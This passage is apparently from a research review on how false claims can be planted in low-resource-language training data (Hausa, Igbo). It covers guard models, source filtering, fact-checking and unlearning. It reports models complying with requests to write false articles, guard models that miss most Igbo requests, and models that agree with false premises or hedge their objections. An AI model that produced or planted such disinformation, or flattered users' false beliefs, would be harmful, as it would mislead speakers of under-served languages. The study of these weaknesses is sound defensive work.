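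The country in the claim had a more consistent effect. Llama generally complied more often for less developed countries. In English, it wrote 65.6% of the requested articles about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. The correlation with the United Nations' development index was modest (−0.35), and it wasn't significant in Urdu, Farsi and Nepali. Still, it suggests that false stories about less developed countries may be easier to produce in English too.

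These differences probably matter little to someone who wants to plant text. A model that writes two out of three requested articles in English can supply thousands, and a translation program can put them into Hausa. The Pravda network copies and translates existing articles, so it doesn't need a model to invent anything. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old, and newer models may refuse more often.

The guard model has a clearer weakness in Igbo, where it flagged fewer than one request in ten. But it flagged more requests in Urdu than in English, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain its performance. Two earlier versions flagged about 10% of requests or less in every language. Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a new defamation category, which doesn't cover falsehoods that defame nobody, such as a claim that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency.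 In any case, the nurse's question isn't the kind of request a guard model is meant to block.

### Filtering the training data

Lu and Koehn designed their planting experiment around the assumption that filters often fail on text in languages other than English, but they didn't test it. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way to add low-resource languages to existing models, calls for stricter screening before pretraining, on the grounds that safety behaviour carried over from English is unlikely to be enough.

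English filters may not be much better than those for other languages at catching planted claims, though, because the usual quality rules don't test for truth in any language. A difference arises when developers know which publishers to distrust and remove them.

Bergmanis and colleagues did this for Russian when they built TildeOpen, their model for 34 European languages. Their lists of blocked sites apply to every language and include the Pravda network, other outlets under EU sanctions, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. After removing these sites, they still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the Russian data. They therefore used a program to sort the documents into 200 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. In total, this filtering removed about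 5% of the Russian documents.

They justify such a broad filter by pointing to Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people may publish on LGBT subjects. Russian text on these topics is one-sided partly because people who disagree cannot safely publish. The researchers also cite NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, but this is weaker support because the later test from Manchester and Bern found a much lower rate.

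A topic filter removes accurate text along with propaganda. An exiled newspaper's report on the invasion would probably fall into the same group as a state broadcaster's, and a harmless article about Napoleon could be removed with the history group. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They haven't tested the model for bias or safety, and training a second version without the filter would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much the filter changed the model's answers.

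The same method would be harder to use in Hausa because someone would first have to work out which sites and topics to distrust. It would also remove accurate text, which is scarce. In the earlier measles vaccine example, deleting the topic would remove the 57 accurate Hausa pages along with the 1,000 false ones, and the model's Hausa answers would then depend on what it had learned in other languages. That might improve answers about a well-known vaccine, but it would be a loss for a local subject that no other language covers.

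A model built for a particular country does not necessarily resist propaganda aimed at that country. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models adapted for post-Soviet languages. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The study attributes this more to the training text, the languages covered and the form of the prompts than to where a model came from.

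### Whether models reject false statements

If a false claim gets through filtering, the model may still have learned enough to reject it. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWORD* with 500 facts from Wikidata. They made four false versions of each fact by swapping in a wrong name, then asked five models in eight languages whether each statement was true.

Llama 3.1 8B rejected 69.5% of the false statements with a random wrong subject in English, but only 24.8% in Korean. It also accepted more of the true statements in Korean (88.4%, against 80.1% in English), so it seems to have called most Korean statements true whether or not they were. Qwen3 8B tended to reject Korean statements, including 89.2% of the same false ones, and accepted only 40.1% of the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected these false statements at similar rates in English (81.0%) and Korean (78.4%), but it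 had an advantage because it had written the test sentences.

Korean is not a low-resource language, and the test did not include any. But developers who adapt models to small languages often start from small open models like Llama. A tendency to accept any statement as true would be dangerous in a model trained on planted text, and a refusal test would not detect it.

People may also ask questions that take a planted claim for granted. A parent in Katsina, for example, might ask in Hausa where to complain about the hospital that hid the deaths. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests of this kind in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers put false statements from exam questions into requests for study materials or academic papers. The models pushed back in only 65.3% of their answers. In 29.4% of all answers, they mixed objections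 with praise or agreement, often putting the agreement first.

When the models objected to false statements in Hindi, Yoruba or Chinese, they mostly did so indirectly, for example by calling the statement controversial. A shortage of text can't fully explain this, because Chinese has plenty. The researchers point out that speakers of these languages often communicate less directly, and the models may have learned this from them. A study with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous answers can leave readers believing the false statement. However, the paper also cites earlier work in which models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

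These tests use facts that the models had a fair chance of learning. They are therefore more relevant to a general claim about measles vaccines than to the Katsina story, which a model can't learn to reject if nobody has written a denial.

### Checking the sources

Khan and colleagues also tried a fact-checking step. Before writing an article, Llama turned the request into a search query, and a search engine returned five pages, leaving out sites on a list of unreliable sources. Llama wrote the article only if it found that the pages supported the claim. This reduced false articles by up to 53%. As a check, the researchers had also included 400 requests based on true claims, and many of these were blocked too because Llama tended to reject anything it couldn't confirm.

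The check often worked best when the language matched the region, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal. In Igbo, accuracy was low throughout. The Igbo result is better evidence of a weak safeguard in a low-resource language than the refusal rates are. The likely cause is a shortage of pages to search, which refusal training can't fix.

It also shows why source checking is difficult in a data void. A cautious system will reject the story about the hospital in Katsina if its search finds nothing, but may accept it if the search finds only the Hausa website, because it is then checking the story against the story's own source. Requiring a second, independent source would prevent this, but would also block true reports that only one local newspaper had covered.

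*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) compared several ways of tampering with the evidence given to fact-checking models, including removing passages and mixing in replacements. Subtly altering the most important passage did the most damage in every language tested, so this weakness isn't confined to languages where safety training works badly.

### Removing a claim after training

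Once a company discovers that its model repeats a false story, it can try to make the model forget it, which researchers call unlearning. Lu and Koehn tried this on the models in which they had planted false news. They wrote new true and false articles about the same stories, worded differently from the originals, and trained each model to minimise

loss on the true articles − loss on the false articles

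Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Training therefore keeps the model good at predicting the true articles and makes it worse at predicting the false ones. Nothing limits how much worse the model can get, so the researchers stopped training once the quality of its answers about the true stories had fallen by more than 20%.

They repeated this with the false articles in different languages. For models that had learned the claims in a language other than English, false answers changed as follows:

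| Language of the removal articles | Questions in English | Questions in the source language | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Down 90% | Down 55%, then no further | Down 63% in high-resource languages, less or even up in low-resource ones |
| The source language | Up 11% | Down 97% | Little change in high-resource languages, down 84% in low-resource ones |
| Half English, half the source language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

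A fourth approach used articles in 20 languages, from Spanish to Lingala, in which no claims had been planted. It reduced false answers in the three of those languages that the researchers checked, but increased them by 30% in English, 25% in the original high-resource languages and 117% in the low-resource ones. These are relative changes, so a 117% rise could mean going from 10 false answers in 100 to about 22. Lu and Koehn think that during unlearning the model learns shortcuts that block a claim in some languages but leave it available through others.

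A company that removed the Katsina story in English and checked only in English could therefore miss that people asking in Hausa still got the story nearly half as often as before. Adding Hausa articles to the removal would solve this, and the combined method also did the least damage in the experiment. Accuracy on maths and science questions in Hausa stayed at 30% after combined removal but fell to 7% after removal in the source language alone.

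The company would need to know that the story came from Hausa. To identify the source language, Lu and Koehn suggest translating the false claim into several languages and checking which version the model predicts unusually well.

### Later tests of removal

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, largely confirm that removal in English is not enough. They taught Qwen2.5 7B facts about invented authors in one language, then trained it in English to say that it didn't know the facts about some of them. The scores show how well it could still answer in the original language, out of 100:

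| Language in which the model learned the facts | Before removal | After removal in English | After removal in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Removal in English had no effect on what the model had learned in Chinese, despite the abundance of Chinese text. It had the largest effect on Turkish, which shares the Latin script with English. So the weakness isn't specific to low-resource languages, and removal in English might work better for Hausa, also written mostly in Latin letters, than for Chinese. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) also argue against Lu and Koehn's emphasis on how much text a language has. In their ten-language test, forgetting stayed mostly in the language where they trained it, and similar sentence structure best predicted where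 it spread. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found that forgetting often passes between closely related languages but weakens across scripts.

In another study, however, removing facts through one language seemed to make a model forget them in other languages too, though much of this apparent forgetting was probably general damage to the model. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 8B recent facts in ten languages, including Swahili, and then removed some of them through one language at a time. With a method called NPO, the share of exact answers about the removed facts fell from 70% to 0.6% in the language used for removal and to 3.3% in the others. But in those other languages, the share of exact answers about similar facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 70% to 28%, and the model's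 score on a general reading test dropped from 81% to 57%.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, dispute the finding that adding languages can backfire. When they removed facts in several languages together, forgetting improved in every language they had left out. They favour their own method, which finds and removes the part of the weights holding the unwanted facts, rather than training the model to predict the text badly. This may explain the difference, although their test languages were also all widely used and usually included English. With most standard methods, forgetting still failed to spread across languages. Newer models did better, with Llama 4 ahead of Llama 3, so Lu and Koehn's exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

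A model may retain a claim even after training appears to have removed it. By adjusting their models' activations, Xiang and colleagues recovered about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Ordinary users can't do this, but the result suggests that training had mostly suppressed the facts rather than erased them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found a related problem in tests unrelated to language. After retraining on true facts, models chose the right capital city in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but their decisions in a game that depended on those facts did not reliably recover. A company that tests its models only with direct questions could miss such effects in any language.

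### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have measured planted claims and weaker safeguards together. Lu and Koehn planted claims without testing refusals, and Khan and colleagues' refusal tests involved no planted claims. The evidence shows that refusals are often weaker in low-resource languages, that one guard model and one fact-checking system worked badly in Igbo, and that removing a claim only in English can leave it in the language it came from. Developers may also filter Hausa less carefully, and models may object less clearly to falsehoods in it, but no one has shown that either lets more planted claims through.

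A direct test would be to plant the same invented story in Hausa in two copies of a model, then give one copy extra refusal training in Hausa. Researchers could ask both copies about the story in Hausa and English and count how often each repeated it. They could then run the test again with better filtering or accuracy training instead. The refusal training would probably make little difference, since the questions would be harmless.
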